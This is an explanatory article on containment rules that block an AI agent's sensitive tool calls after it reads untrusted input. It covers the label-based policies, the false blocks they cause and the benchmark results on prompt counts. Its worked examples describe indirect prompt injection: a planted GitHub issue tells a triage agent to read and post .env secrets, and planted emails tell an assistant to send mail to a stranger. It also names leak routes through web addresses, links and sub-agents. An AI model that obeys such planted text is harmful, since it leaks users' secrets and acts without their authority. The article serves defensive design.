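# Blocking an AI agent's sensitive tool calls after untrusted input, and the cost in false blocks

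## The attack, the rule, and one example followed through

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to functions, called tools, that let it act as well as write. One tool might read email, and another might edit a file or make a payment. Companies use agents to sort inboxes, triage bug reports and search the web, and nearly all of that work involves reading text that strangers wrote. A stranger can exploit this by hiding instructions for the agent in an ordinary-looking email, web page or bug report. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

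A containment rule is a defence that sits outside the model. The program that runs the tools tracks whether the model has read untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. Once it has, the program blocks calls to sensitive tools (those whose misuse would cause harm worth preventing) or asks a person to approve each call first. The agent can still read, reason and use its other tools. The rule works however cleverly the attacker writes, but it also blocks some legitimate work, and most of the difficulty in writing a good rule is in keeping those false blocks down.

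### How a bug report turns into an action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that these agents share. The program keeps the conversation history as a list of messages, starting with the developer's general instructions and then the user's task. At each turn, it sends the model the whole history and a description of every tool and its parameters. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the history as a new message, and starts the next turn. The loop ends when the model returns text without a tool call.

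The model can only request a tool call, which it does by producing a string. The program parses that string as a request, and the application decides whether to carry it out. A containment rule applies at this last step, before the tool runs.

The agent is vulnerable when tool results come back. Each message has a role (developer, user, model or tool), but the program flattens the history into a single string before every turn, and the model has only learned to give some roles more weight than others. Nothing within a tool result separates a bug report from a sentence in it that reads like an order, because both are the same kind of text from the same source. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that modern models resist obvious attempts well, but that the agent "only has to be wrong once".

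Developers have tried to fix this on the model's side by writing system prompts that tell the model to treat tool results as data, or by filtering suspicious phrases out of the input. Microsoft objects that such prompts make known attacks succeed less often but don't rule out new ones, and that filters remove real content and need retuning as attackers adapt. Costa and colleagues have some evidence for the point about prompts. They ran several agent designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in some of the data an agent reads. Without a check on tool calls, every design let practical attacks through. Their models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both since superseded, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow the same planted instructions, but current models still receive instructions and data as a single string.

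### What the rule assumes, and its four parts

Any such rule needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can see the effects of some tool calls, for instance by reading a public comment. The attacker cannot see the model's prompts or replies.

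The rule also depends on trustworthy tool code, because in Microsoft's version the tools themselves mark what they return as trusted or untrusted. Nor can the rule protect against malicious code in the package that contains it. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Python package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Both contained code that steals credentials, and Microsoft took the project's repository offline.

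The threat model also excludes the model's own mistakes. A model can misinterpret the user's request or make a pointless call even when everything it has read is trustworthy, and a rule triggered by untrusted input won't block that call.

Within those limits, whoever writes a rule has to settle four things:

1. Which inputs count as untrusted.
2. Which tools the rule covers. A rule that names particular tools and leaves the others usable is tool-scoped.
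3. What condition the program checks before it runs one of those tools.
4. What the program does when the condition fails. It can refuse the call, ask a person for approval of that one call, or narrow what the call may do.

The condition usually depends on labels. A trust label (called an integrity label by Microsoft and in the research literature) marks a piece of content as trusted or untrusted based on where it came from. A confidentiality label records who may read the content, in the simplest case by marking it public or private. The program also keeps a context label for everything the model has read so far in the run. One untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted, and one private item makes it private.

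Costa and colleagues give two basic conditions. The first covers consequential actions. A sensitive call may run only if the label on the call, and on every argument in it, is trusted. The second covers leaks. A call may send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the information. In set notation, this is R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set of people allowed to read the information. They warn that the second condition alone limits the damage a call can do but does not prevent prompt injection, because planted text can still cause the call.

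A rule of this kind can make two kinds of error. A false block occurs when the program refuses a harmless call that serves the user's real task, or holds it for approval. A missed attack occurs when the program allows a harmful call caused by planted text. Both errors arise because the check looks only at labels and never at meaning, so no wording can change its decision, but it also cannot identify a harmless request.

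### The triage agent under attack

Microsoft published its worked example on 20 May 2026 to introduce FIDES, an experimental feature of Agent Framework that builds on the work of Costa and colleagues. The agent in the example triages issues (bug reports and requests) in a GitHub code repository. It has four tools: `read_issue`; `read_file`, to quote relevant source code; `post_comment`, to ask follow-up questions and reply; and `write_file`, to patch obvious typos.

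An attacker opens a public issue about a build that fails on macOS and includes a plausible linker error. Below the error, the attacker adds a paragraph made to look like a system message. In it, the attacker claims that the user is a maintainer who has already authorised access to the repository's secrets for debugging. The attacker then tells the agent to read `.env` (where developers often keep passwords and keys), post the contents as a reply to the issue, and not mention the instruction.

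In the developer's setup, `read_issue` labels its results untrusted because the developer doesn't control the issue authors. It also labels them public if the repository is public. `read_file` labels its results private. `write_file` is declared not to accept an untrusted context, and the declaration for `post_comment` caps the context's confidentiality at public. Before each call, the program compares the tool's declaration with the context label and asks a person if they conflict.

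The run starts with only the developer's instructions and the user's task in the history, so the context is trusted and public.

| Call the agent makes | Label on the result | Context label afterwards | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue`, the malicious issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | runs the call |
| `read_file`, for `.env` | trusted, private | untrusted, private | runs the call |
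| `post_comment`, with the secrets in the body | none | untrusted, private | stops the call: the context is private and the cap is public |
| `write_file`, to overwrite a build configuration | none | untrusted, private | stops the call: the context is untrusted and the tool does not accept that |

The last row is a variant Microsoft adds, in which the planted text asks for a file change instead of a comment, or for both.

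By the second row, the agent has followed the attacker's instructions and the secrets are in its context, but nothing has left the repository. The rule now only has to block two calls, the comment and `write_file`, and each is covered by a different check. The confidentiality cap blocks the comment, which would otherwise be posted regardless of the declaration on `write_file`. That declaration stops the attacker from changing the build configuration, which wouldn't require reading any secrets.

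Microsoft writes that the program refuses the write "outright", but the settings it prints turn both refusals into approval requests. A person sees the tool's name and the label that caused the conflict, and can approve the call anyway. If the labels are correct and every call passes through the check, neither call runs without somebody's consent in this configuration, whatever the model was persuaded of. The walkthrough is an illustration, and Microsoft reports no trial runs of it and no rate at which a model follows the planted text.

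The rule applies only to tool calls. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so an issue that leads the agent to write a misleading summary, or to rate a serious bug as trivial, gets past both checks. Microsoft's example also turns off a default setting that has a second model, without tools, read untrusted text in place of the main model. With that setting on, the planted paragraph would never reach the model that chooses the tool calls, though the checks on those calls would be the same.

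### The same rule and an honest typo

Now suppose the issue is genuine. A reader reports that the README misspells "receive" as "recieve". The user tells the agent to fix the typo reported in the issue and thank the person who found it. The agent was given `write_file` to make this kind of edit.

The agent reads the issue, which makes the context untrusted and public. It then reads the README to find the line. Because `read_file` labels everything it returns as private, the context becomes untrusted and private. When the agent calls `write_file` with the corrected text, the program blocks the call because the context is untrusted. This is a false block, since there was no attack and the user asked for exactly this change. The program also blocks the thank-you comment, because the context is private and the cap on `post_comment` is public. The check cannot detect that the README, which is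 in a public repository, was never secret.

The rule therefore affects both ordinary uses Microsoft gives for these tools. After the agent reads a file to quote it, it cannot post the quotation on a public issue without approval. It can fix a typo, as long as it did not learn of the typo from an issue. If the user had described the spelling mistake directly and the agent had read only the README, the context would have stayed trusted and the write would have gone through.

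The user asked for a write but did not say what to write, and the content of the correction came from the issue, so the user's request alone cannot settle whether to allow the write. Suppose the issue instead reported a typo in the README's installation command and gave a "corrected" command that downloads the attacker's program. The wording of the user's request, the tools, the order of the calls and the labels after each step would all be the same, but the original write is harmless and this one would compromise everyone who follows the instructions. A rule that works only on these labels must either allow both writes or block both. To allow only the harmless one, a designer needs another source of information, such as a person who looks at the proposed change.

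Microsoft describes the check on `write_file` in two ways. In one passage, the program refuses to run the function if its inputs, the path or the body, came from an untrusted source. In another, it checks the call against everything the model has read so far. These checks could give different results if a user dictates both the file name and the exact replacement text after the agent has read an issue. The write seems permissible under the first description but not under the second. Microsoft's reference documentation for the feature matches the second, basing the check on the current context label. In the simplest agent that Costa and colleagues describe, both checks give the same result because the model writes all the arguments itself, and they inherit the label of whatever it had read. The results differ only in designs that pass a value to the tool without the model retyping it.

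### What the example does about comments

A larger mismatch concerns `post_comment`. Microsoft introduces the example by saying that the program refuses to post a comment while any untrusted content is in scope, but in the printed code the only restriction on `post_comment` is the confidentiality cap. When Microsoft later walks through the attack, it gives the private context as the reason for the refusal. The documentation has the same code but a reworded introductory sentence, in which the trigger is "untrusted/private content".

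A third version appears in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which discusses a very similar attack that researchers had demonstrated on coding assistants. A malicious issue in a public repository asks for material from a private one. There the policy stops a public post when the context is untrusted and private at once, and Microsoft says that work confined to public repositories, or to private ones, can finish without a person. Taken literally, the three conditions sort comments on a public issue like this:

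| Context when the agent comments | Refuse if untrusted (the introduction) | Refuse if private (the code) | Refuse if both (the coding-assistant case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | runs | runs | runs |
| untrusted, public | stops | runs | runs |
| trusted, private | runs | stops | runs |
| untrusted, private | stops | stops | stops |

All three stop the theft of the `.env` file, so the walkthrough doesn't show how they differ, but the second row does. An issue might ask for no secrets and only tell the agent to reply with a link to a "patched installer". Because nothing private is in the context, the code as printed lets the agent post the link under the project's name. Costa and colleagues warn that a confidentiality condition limits an injection without preventing it, and this missed attack is an example.

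The stricter condition in Microsoft's introduction would catch it, along with every other comment the agent tries to post after reading an issue. For a triage agent, that is nearly all of its comments. A developer who wants that protection can give `post_comment` the same declaration as `write_file`, but should expect to approve each reply by hand or have an agent that no longer replies. The printed code seems more usable for this job, as long as whoever adopts it knows that it protects the project's secrets but doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent post comments in the project's name.

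One setting makes it harder to be sure what the printed code does. The configuration lists the tools that may run even when the context is untrusted, and `read_issue` is the only one. This could mean that every other tool is blocked in an untrusted context unless it declares otherwise, which would bring `post_comment` back under the stricter rule. But in Microsoft's walkthrough, `read_file` runs right after the agent reads the malicious issue, even though it is not on the list and declares nothing about trust. If the walkthrough is right, a tool that declares nothing about trust can run in an untrusted context.

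The feature has also kept changing since May. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* lists several fixes to how the feature classifies replayed messages and binds approvals in version 1.26.0, from November 2026, so the published example may not match the current package. A developer can check by having the agent read one public issue and no files, then post a comment. If the comment appears without an approval request, the current rule guards only against leaks.

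## Why restrict only the sensitive tools

In the triage example, the program let the agent open `.env` after it had read a malicious issue, and intervened only when the agent tried to post a comment or change a file. A developer could choose a simpler policy: block every tool call once anything untrusted arrives, ask a person before every risky call without keeping any labels, or refuse to build an agent that can read strangers' text, see secrets and send messages in the same run. Each of these stops something that a tool-scoped rule lets through, so the case for scoping depends on how much useful work they prevent or delay.

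### One email task under four policies

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. Suppose the agent can search the mailbox, open an email, fetch a web page and send an email, and the program labels all incoming mail untrusted.

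Blanket blocking refuses every call once untrusted input has arrived. Here, that happens at the first search, because the results include subject lines written by strangers. The agent then cannot open the emails it found. If the search returns full texts, the agent can still summarize them in its reply, and the user can paste the summary into a message. Blanket blocking stops the attack, but it also prevents any task in which the agent has to read one thing to find out what to read next.

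Under an always-ask policy, the agent searches and reads freely, but the program asks the user before every send. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code as working this way: it makes read-only calls on its own and needs the user's approval for others. In the Project X task, the user approves the message to the manager and rejects the one to the stranger. The policy needs no labels, so it can't fail because of a wrong label. It also gives the user a chance to catch the model's own mistakes, such as a summary addressed to the wrong manager. But the program asks even when the user has dictated the whole message and the agent has read nothing.

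A tool-scoped containment rule removes that last kind of prompt, since the program asks only if untrusted input came first. This means fewer prompts for requests such as telling the manager that the user is away on Friday, but not for the Project X task, where the agent has to read email before it can write the summary.

For tools that send data out, Kolluri's team requires only one of the two basic conditions. Either the context must be trusted, or every recipient must be allowed to read what went into the message. If the manager received every email the agent opened, the summary goes out without a prompt, but a message to the attacker still needs one. As with the triage agent's comments, this rule guards against leaks but not planted content, so a false progress report could still reach the manager.

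The remaining policy applies before the agent runs. The developer never gives one agent all the abilities the theft requires.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could leak the data. He writes partly for people who connect ready-made tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this. They usually can't add a check between the model and the tools, and he advises them to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because that rate is considered a failure in web security.

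A single MCP server can provide all three abilities, so counting tools won't reveal the combination. Willison's example is GitHub's own server, which could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes that others can see).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, meaning until the agent starts again with an empty context, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

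- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's wording is broader than Willison's. Suppose the triage agent works only on a public repository and has no access to private data. It falls outside the trifecta, but a planted issue could still get it to change the installation command in the README. Under Meta's wording, changing a file counts as changing state, and a repository that other people install software from would reasonably count as a sensitive system, so the agent would have all three properties.

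Meta considers an email assistant much like the Project X agent and removes each property in turn. Without untrustworthy inputs, the assistant handles mail only from trusted senders such as close friends. That would work for Project X until a new supplier wrote, because the agent couldn't handle the supplier's mail. Without private data, the assistant runs in something like a test environment and can't do the job. Without free communication, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If the manager is a trusted recipient, the Project X agent can finish the task without needing a person's approval.

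The table compares the policies on two honest requests and two attacks. It assumes that sending email is the only call listed as sensitive, and that the developer who applied the Rule of Two limited email to a fixed list of recipients and removed web access.

| Policy | User dictates a note to the manager | Summarise Project X mail and send it | Planted order to email a stranger | Planted order to fetch a web address containing the mail's text |
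|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket blocking | runs | refused, at the latest when sending | refused | refused |
| Always ask | asks | asks once | asks | runs |
| Ask after untrusted input | runs | asks once | asks | runs |
| Rule of Two | runs | runs | refused | no tool for it |

The bottom row looks best because the developer could list the manager in advance and the task didn't require the web. The same agent could not answer a new client or check a supplier's website, even in runs where it had read nothing untrusted.

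The Rule of Two and a tool-scoped rule can impose similar restrictions. A fixed recipient list, for example, restricts one sensitive tool. If a task needs all three properties, Meta calls for supervision, such as human approval. Meta also allows an agent to start a session with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A program that manages this switch is already removing tools according to what the agent has read. Deciding at design time lets a reviewer check the configuration without trusting labels on individual emails, while deciding during the run restricts the agent only when untrusted input has arrived.

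### Older systems with the same trade-off

Designers of operating systems faced this choice decades ago. In a 1977 report, K. J. Biba set out a low-water-mark policy, under which a program's trust level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Fraser (2001) built this policy into LOMAC, an add-on for the Linux kernel. LOMAC divides a computer into a high level, which holds critical parts such as system programs and configuration files, and a low level, which holds network servers, downloads and users' own files. When a high-level process reads a low-level file, LOMAC permanently demotes the process. It keeps running, but it can no longer modify high-level files or send signals to high-level processes.

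This is in effect a tool-scoped rule, and it produces false blocks for the same reason. Fraser notes that LOMAC cannot distinguish a program that an attacker has taken over from one that has read low-level data and still works properly. If a high-level program reads one downloaded file and then tries to update its own high-level settings file, LOMAC refuses the write even though nothing has gone wrong. In the manual page for a later version, Feldman and Fraser warn that some programs, including the system logger, may need a restart after LOMAC starts in order to keep working.

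Fraser describes choosing which files LOMAC should protect as a trade-off between protection and compatibility. Making every file high-level would give the most protection, but compatibility would be greatest if every file were low-level, because LOMAC would then never stop a low-level program from writing. He leaned towards compatibility and drew the line roughly where Unix already separates the administrator's files from everyone else's. Unix would have made many of LOMAC's refusals anyway, so users noticed LOMAC less.

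The programming language Perl applies the idea to individual values. In its taint mode, Perl marks all data from outside the program, such as command-line arguments and file contents. The program can compute freely with marked values, but it stops with a fatal error if it uses one in a command that starts a shell or modifies files, directories or processes. For example, it can use a file name supplied by an outsider to open a file for reading, but not for writing.

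Taint mode does not check printing either. An outsider who can choose the file name may be able to get a program to open a private file and print its contents, since taint mode permits both operations. The documentation therefore warns programmers to be careful about what they print. The same gap appears in the last column of the table above, where the agent leaks the mail through a tool that no one had listed as sensitive.

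### How many prompts the condition saves

Kolluri and colleagues measured the difference between asking every time and asking only after untrusted input. They used two metrics. *Human-in-the-loop load* (HITL load) is the total number of times a person has to step in, summed over the tasks that the agent completes. *TCR@k*, the task completion rate at k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions in each. If vᵢ is the number of calls in the run for task i that need approval, and there are n tasks, then:

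- HITL load = the sum of vᵢ over completed tasks
- TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

If an agent completes three tasks with zero, one and three approvals and fails a fourth after six, the HITL load is 4, TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%. Kolluri and colleagues leave approvals in failed runs, such as these six, out of both metrics because a real user would probably stop an agent that was making no progress. In most of their failed runs, the agent kept repeating calls that failed the check, so an actual user would see more prompts than the HITL load includes.

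They ran the same simple agent on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks, with no attacks present, and repeated each experiment five times. In the always-ask version, every consequential call needs approval. In the other version, a call needs approval only if it fails the label check. The full results are:

| Model | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | HITL load, always ask | HITL load, ask after untrusted input | TCR@0, always ask | TCR@0, ask after untrusted input |
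|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 59.4 | 39.4 | 28.0% | 38.4% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 48.2 | 32.4 | 24.3% | 35.5% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 48.6 | 34.6 | 32.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 52.0 | 40.4 | 35.1% | 43.4% |

The label check removed 22% (GPT-5) to 34% (GPT-4o) of the prompts and raised the share of tasks finished without help by 8 to 11 percentage points. The paper's main text reports a 9.7-point gain without naming a model, but the figure matches the o4-mini row.

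For any given run, the label check can't make the program ask more often, because the calls that fail the check are a subset of the consequential calls. The experiment measured how much less often it asks, which depends on the tasks. GPT-5's load varied a lot between repeats, with a standard deviation of about 14 under always-ask and 13 under the label check, so the 22% is a rough figure.

Most of these tasks needed only one approval. With GPT-5, allowing one approval per task raised completion from 35.1% to 63.2% under always-ask, and from 43.4% to 66.2% with the label check. With three approvals, the two versions had equal completion rates. A user who runs a few tasks a day might reasonably prefer the extra prompts to the work of labelling every data source. The label check also saves almost no prompts when an agent reads untrusted text before almost everything it does, as on WASP, a benchmark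 for browser agents.

The better argument for asking less often is that people may review each request more carefully. Costa's and Kolluri's papers both warn of confirmation fatigue, where people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading. If that happens, fewer prompts could improve security as well as reduce work. The AgentDojo comparison can't show this because it assumes that the person always rejects a call caused by an attack.

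Dropping an approval prompt also removes a check on the model's own mistakes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that work can continue, which would commit the company to a contract nobody authorised. If everything the agent read was internal and trusted, a containment rule would let the payment through. A developer may want to require approval for every call like this one, whatever the context label, and use the label check for the rest.

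The experiment did not test blanket blocking, but its results imply an upper limit on the share of tasks an agent could complete under it. A run that makes no tool call after its first untrusted input also makes no sensitive call in an untrusted context, so it needs no approval under the label check. Blanket blocking could therefore complete at most 35.5% of the tasks with o3-mini and 43.4% with GPT-5 on the same runs. The actual figures would probably be lower, because an agent often has to read several things before it can answer.

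The same column shows roughly how many tasks an agent would complete if a tool-scoped rule refused calls outright instead of asking for approval. With GPT-5, completion would fall from 72.3% to about 43.4%, although the agent might sometimes find another way to finish after a refusal. Blanket blocking can't complete more tasks than that on the same runs, while a tool-scoped rule that asks can recover the 29% of tasks lost to refusals, most of them with one approval.

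### Whether newer models still need the rule

These restrictions would be pointless if models had stopped following planted instructions. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found some evidence that they have in *Language-Based Agent Control*. They tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They paired each of 21 user tasks with each of five attacks, for 105 combinations, and presented the planted text in three formats. With no policy checks, every model resisted every attack.

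The result is impressive but is weak evidence about how the models would fare against a determined attacker. Zero successes in 105 independent trials would still be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 3%, and these trials were not independent because they reused the same five attacks. The agent designs may also have helped the models resist. The team's own system, Elba, uses a fresh model call to read each piece of data and marks the task and the input separately.

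More importantly, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can keep rewriting an attack until it works. Zhou and colleagues point to GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences in 2026. Kolluri's paper cites a 2025 study in which Milad Nasr and colleagues defeated a combination of two training-based defences in every attempt and broke 12 other defences with similar ease.

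Zhou and colleagues simulated successful attacks to test how much a policy helps once an attack works. Whenever a model call in Elba received text containing AgentDojo's planted instruction, they replaced the call's whole prompt with that text, so that the model took the attacker's instruction as its task. They ran the 105 combinations seven times for each model, with and without the policy. Their policy follows Biba's principle by lowering a model's privileges to those of the data's source when the model reads untrusted data.

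| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the policy | Tasks completed without the policy | Tasks completed with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 67% | 40% |

No attack succeeded in the 2,940 runs with the policy on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring flagged 29 of them because it counts merely opening a certain web address as a successful attack. The researchers checked all 29 by hand and found no violation.

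Because the experiment forces the model to obey, these percentages show what happens after the model has been fooled, not how often an attacker would succeed in practice. Once the model has been fooled, the policy's protection doesn't depend on which model is in use.

Even when no one attacked, Elba completed 64 of 84 honest Slack tasks across the four models without the policy and only 37 with it. The policy stopped no standard AgentDojo attack that the models would have let through, and it reduced the number of completed tasks by about two-fifths. A developer could reasonably decide that this loss is too large for an agent that can do little harm. An agent that can move money or publish code is different, because one successful attack may do more harm than losing all those tasks. Elba also refuses calls outright, and asking a person instead would recover some of the lost tasks.

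### What stays open to the attacker

A rule that restricts only the sensitive tools does not protect against misuse of the others. Once the agent has read planted text, the attacker may be choosing every search it runs and every file it opens. LOMAC had the same limit, since a compromised server could not alter system files but could still destroy low-level ones.

Some of this misuse is only a nuisance, such as the attacks Costa and colleagues mention that make an agent take extra turns or call expensive tools it doesn't need. Leaks are more serious, and even a tool that seems only to read can cause one. To fetch a web page, the agent has to send an address, and an attacker can have it put stolen text in that address. Willison lists loading an image and giving the user a link to click as other routes. Blocking every tool call wouldn't stop a leak through a link, because the agent can put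 the link in its final reply, which isn't a tool call, and the text leaks when the user clicks.

OpenAI describes the same problem in an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each message stops the agent from sending one unchecked, but the approval "does not undo the sensitive read or prevent disclosure through another permitted path". OpenAI recommends limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send. It also suggests looking for the agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

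If only the sending tool is on the Project X agent's sensitive list, an attacker can still steal the mailbox using the search, the email reader and the web fetcher, which all run without approval. If the developer adds the web fetcher to the list, sending the mail out through either listed tool requires approval. The worst an attacker can then do through unapproved tool calls is waste some searches, though the agent's replies to the user remain unchecked.

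## Deciding which tools and arguments the rule covers

The attacker in the Project X example could steal the mailbox through the web fetcher because the developer had listed only the email tool as sensitive. Fetching a page sounds like reading, so a developer who goes by tool names will probably leave the fetcher off the list. It is safer to go through every tool the agent can call, including those a connected server adds, and work out what each one does and who can see it.

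### Four questions about each tool

For each tool, the developer answers four questions:

1. What is the worst effect a call can have? Microsoft suggests assuming that an attacker, or a mistake by the model, can bring about anything the agent could do for a user.
2. Can someone undo it? A deleted file may come back from a backup, but nobody can take back a secret that a stranger has read.
3. Who can observe the call? This includes the recipients of a message, the members of a shared folder, and the owner of any server that receives a request.
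4. Which arguments carry the danger?

Suppose the Project X assistant now has ten tools, including one that runs commands in a shell, a program that accepts typed instructions for the computer.

| Tool | Effect | Can it be undone? | Who can observe it | Dangerous arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | returns private mail | nothing to undo | nobody outside | none |
| `fetch_page` | sends a request, returns a page | no | whoever runs the site | the address |
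| `save_draft` | stores an unsent message | yes | anyone with access to the mailbox | recipients, links |
| `send_email` | delivers a message | no | the recipients | recipients, body, attachments |
| `create_event` | adds an event, invites people | partly | the participants | participants, description |
| `share_file` | gives someone access to a file | access yes, reading no | that person | file, person |
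| `delete_file` | removes a file | with a backup | anyone who uses the file | file |
| `send_payment` | moves money | rarely | payee and bank | payee, amount |
| `run_command` | runs any shell command | depends on the command | depends on the command | the whole command |
| `start_agent` | gives a task to a second agent | depends on its tools | depends on its tools | task, list of tools |

The last column matters because the arguments of one call can differ in risk. An attacker who controls the body of a message to the manager can mislead the manager, while one who controls the recipient can steal the mailbox's contents. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues would therefore require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but let the body draw on untrusted content such as web search results. This works only if the program can label each argument separately, which it can't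 do in the simplest agent.

### The trusted-action and permitted-flow policies

Costa and colleagues state both basic conditions using labels. The program puts one label on the call, ℓ_f, and one on each argument, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Each label pairs a trust value with a confidentiality value. The symbol ⊔ joins labels by keeping the more restrictive value in each position, so a single untrusted argument makes the result untrusted.

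The *trusted-action policy* lets a consequential call run only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, _)

where T means trusted and the blank means that any confidentiality value will do.

The *permitted-flow policy* requires each argument that a call sends out to satisfy R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set of people allowed to read the argument. If the agent has combined several sources, S contains only the people who may read all of them.

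In a Microsoft example that involves no attacker, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are S = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. A reply to Marco has the recipients R = {Marco}, which is not a subset of S, so the program won't send it without approval.

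The permitted-flow policy does not depend on what caused a call, which is why a false progress report could still reach the manager. The policy gives no protection for a tool that sends nothing. Deleting a file, for example, has no readers, so R is empty, and because the empty set is a subset of every S, the check would pass every deletion an attacker asked for.

The policy limits the damage because the contents of the arguments reach only people who may read them. Costa and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the contents, so someone who can watch the sequence of calls may still infer a little from which ones the agent made.

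The trusted-action policy has the opposite gap. It stops planted text from causing a call, but it lets the agent send private data to anyone while the context is trusted. Costa's team accepts this because the user presumably wanted the disclosure. Researchers call this arrangement robust declassification, which means that private data can go to new readers but untrusted input can't trigger its release.

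A developer can apply either policy alone or join them:

| Context | May all recipients read the content? | Trusted action only | Permitted flow only | Joined by "or" | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | yes | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| trusted | no | runs | stops | runs | stops |
| untrusted | yes | stops | runs | runs | stops |
| untrusted | no | stops | stops | stops | stops |

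Kolluri's team used the "or" version for tools that send data out, so the Project X summary could go to a manager who had received the emails. That version also lets the user deliberately send private figures to a new accountant from a clean context. Joining the policies by "and" would block both of these legitimate messages, along with any that planted text causes the model to send to permitted readers. The "and" version may still suit a tool whose mistakes do serious harm, since it also blocks messages the model addresses to the wrong recipient in a clean context.

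Microsoft has published an "or" policy for a tool that posts to a Teams channel. The post goes through if the context is trusted or if everyone currently in the channel may already read the content, which the policy checks by fetching the member list. Otherwise, the program asks the user and lists the people who would newly learn the information. That list is more useful to the user than a warning about labels alone, but it depends on the server returning the full membership.

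### Conditions for the ten tools

For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues assigned a condition to each of 27 tools. They required a trusted context for 21, including payments, deletions, password changes, hotel bookings and file sharing. Five tools got the "or" version: sending email, creating an event, appending to a file, and posting a direct or channel message. Only the tool for adding participants to an existing event got the "and" version, perhaps because it reveals the event's existing contents.

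A similar assignment for the assistant might be:

| Condition | Tools |
|---|---|
| None | `search_mail`, `save_draft` |
| Trusted context or permitted readers | `fetch_page`, `send_email`, `create_event` |
| Trusted context | `share_file`, `delete_file`, `run_command`, `start_agent` |
| Trusted context and approval every time | `send_payment` |

Payments need approval even in a trusted context because of the model's own mistakes, such as the unauthorised subscription renewal in OpenAI's example.

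Costa's team made two changes to the formulas for its tests. One was to base the trusted-action check only on the call's label, leaving out the labels on the arguments. If an agent can pass along a value without the model reading it, an account number taken straight from an attacker's invoice would pass that check. For `send_payment`, the developer should use the full formula.

The other change made permitted flow stricter. The program also refused to send or write a message containing an untrusted link, because a link can carry data out over the web. Microsoft similarly suggests treating links to any host the developer hasn't approved as a public channel.

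**Fetching a web page.** The developer should assume that anyone can read the web address the assistant requests. Under the "or" condition, the assistant can fetch any page until it reads something untrusted, and after that the address may contain only public information. In the simplest agent, the address inherits the mailbox's private label, so once the assistant has opened an email, even a request for the weather needs approval. A list of approved sites reduces these false blocks, but it is safe only if an attacker can't see the requests those sites receive. Rules that trace an address to its source can prevent more false blocks, but they need a different agent design.

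**Running a command.** The conditions on `delete_file` and `fetch_page` achieve little if the agent can do the same things from a shell. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, had a coding agent list the 143 tools available to it in one session and sort them by ten kinds of effect. For five of the ten, including writing files and reaching the network, removing every other tool with that effect made no difference because the shell could still produce it. The other five needed credentials that the shell didn't have. This was only one session, and the agent sorted the tools from their descriptions. Still, the result suggests that a shell with no credentials and no network access may not need the strictest condition, because it can do much less harm.

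Starting a second agent with the same tools as the first adds no new kind of effect, but the program can lose the label that marks the context as untrusted. Suppose the assistant reads a planted email and starts a second agent with the task "send the contract to this address". If the program treats that task as a trusted user message, the second agent starts with a context labeled trusted, and the rule doesn't block it from sending the contract. The program should either pass the first agent's context label to the second or allow `start_agent` only in a trusted context.

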